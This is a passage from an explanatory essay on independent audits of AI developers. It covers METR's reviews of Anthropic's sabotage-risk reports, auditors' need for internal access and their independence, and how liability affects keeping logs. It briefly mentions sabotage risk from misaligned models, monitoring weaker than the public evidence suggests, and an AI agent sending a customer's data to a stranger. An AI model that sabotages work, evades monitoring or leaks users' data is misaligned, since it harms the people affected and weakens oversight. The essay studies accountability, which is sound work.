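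Access to transcripts from other periods is especially useful because METR could look for earlier signs of the same behaviour and check whether Anthropic had missed incidents in its own search. Anthropic found the fourth incident only because it was preparing records for METR, so the prospect of an outside review had already improved Anthropic's own. Extending the review requires Anthropic's consent, but Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

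An auditor who is allowed to read confidential records but not to publish them can still tell the public whether the published version gives a fair impression. METR was able to make that comparison for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which was based on both the redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report.

In October 2026 METR reviewed a later Anthropic report, which argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, though mainly because the models' abilities were limited. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could publish that conclusion, but readers couldn't examine the examples behind it.

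### Why access and independence aren't enough

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) examined audits by academics, journalists, regulators, civil society groups, law firms and consultants, and found that only some led to accountability. An audit is more likely to have consequences if somebody has the power to act on its findings. METR, for example, can publish a critical review of a company, but it can't fine the company or order it to change a model.

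Access is the other common obstacle. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need to do more than send a model questions and read its answers. They also need access to its internal workings and to documents about how the developer built, tested and deployed it. The Mythos 5 case supports this argument, since Anthropic later withdrew an explanation it had based on the transcript alone. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for legal protection for outside researchers who report flaws in good faith, and for a standard way to pass their reports to every affected developer.

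Auditors may also become less candid if the company they audit decides whether to rehire them. The best evidence comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories had to undergo yearly pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the usual arrangement, in which factories chose and paid their own auditors, with one in which the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less.

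METR's refusal of payment removes one of these pressures, but an AI company can still decline to invite back an investigator whose report it disliked. Random assignment would be hard to copy while so few organisations can do this work, so rechecking is more practical. A second team could examine a random part of the same transcripts without seeing the first team's conclusions, and the two could publish how often they disagreed. Legislators could also set the terms of access, much as Illinois has made yearly independent audits a legal requirement.

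### Does liability discourage keeping logs?

A company can use its logs to find violations, but people can also use them as evidence to sue the company. If a shop keeps the transcript in which its agent sent a customer's data to a stranger, the customer's lawyer may obtain it. If the shop deletes transcripts after a week, the customer may be unable to prove anything. Liability can therefore encourage a company to keep fewer records, particularly if victims are unlikely to discover the harm themselves. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic first reached had noticed the attacks on them.

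The law limits this incentive, but mostly once a company can anticipate a lawsuit. US federal courts then require it to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records. In *Epic v. Google*, a competition case, a judge found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats, which it deleted after 24 hours by default. In 2023 the judge told the jury it could infer that the missing messages would have hurt Google's case. A company that deletes records on a regular schedule before anyone complains runs much less risk.

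Companies also have reasons to keep records. Developers use transcripts to find faults and improve models, and a log can limit the damage from an incident. If OpenAI had deleted the transcript, it would have had little evidence for its assurance that its model hadn't accessed anyone's medical records, and it would have had to treat every record the model could have reached as possibly exposed.

Liability may discourage companies from analysing logs more than from keeping them. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others who respond to data breaches. It reports that lawyers often restrict who sees an investigator's findings, and sometimes tell the investigator not to write a final report, so that people suing the company can't obtain it. An AI company could similarly store every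 transcript but avoid searching them for violations, or search them and write down as little as possible.

Two rules reduce this problem in aviation. Airliners must carry flight recorders, so an airline can't protect itself by keeping no data. US law also bars the use of National Transportation Safety Board accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, but allows the use of facts its investigators gather. Similar rules for AI could require developers to keep transcripts of high-risk runs for several years and bar the use of an independent investigator's conclusions in court. People harmed by an agent could still use the transcripts.
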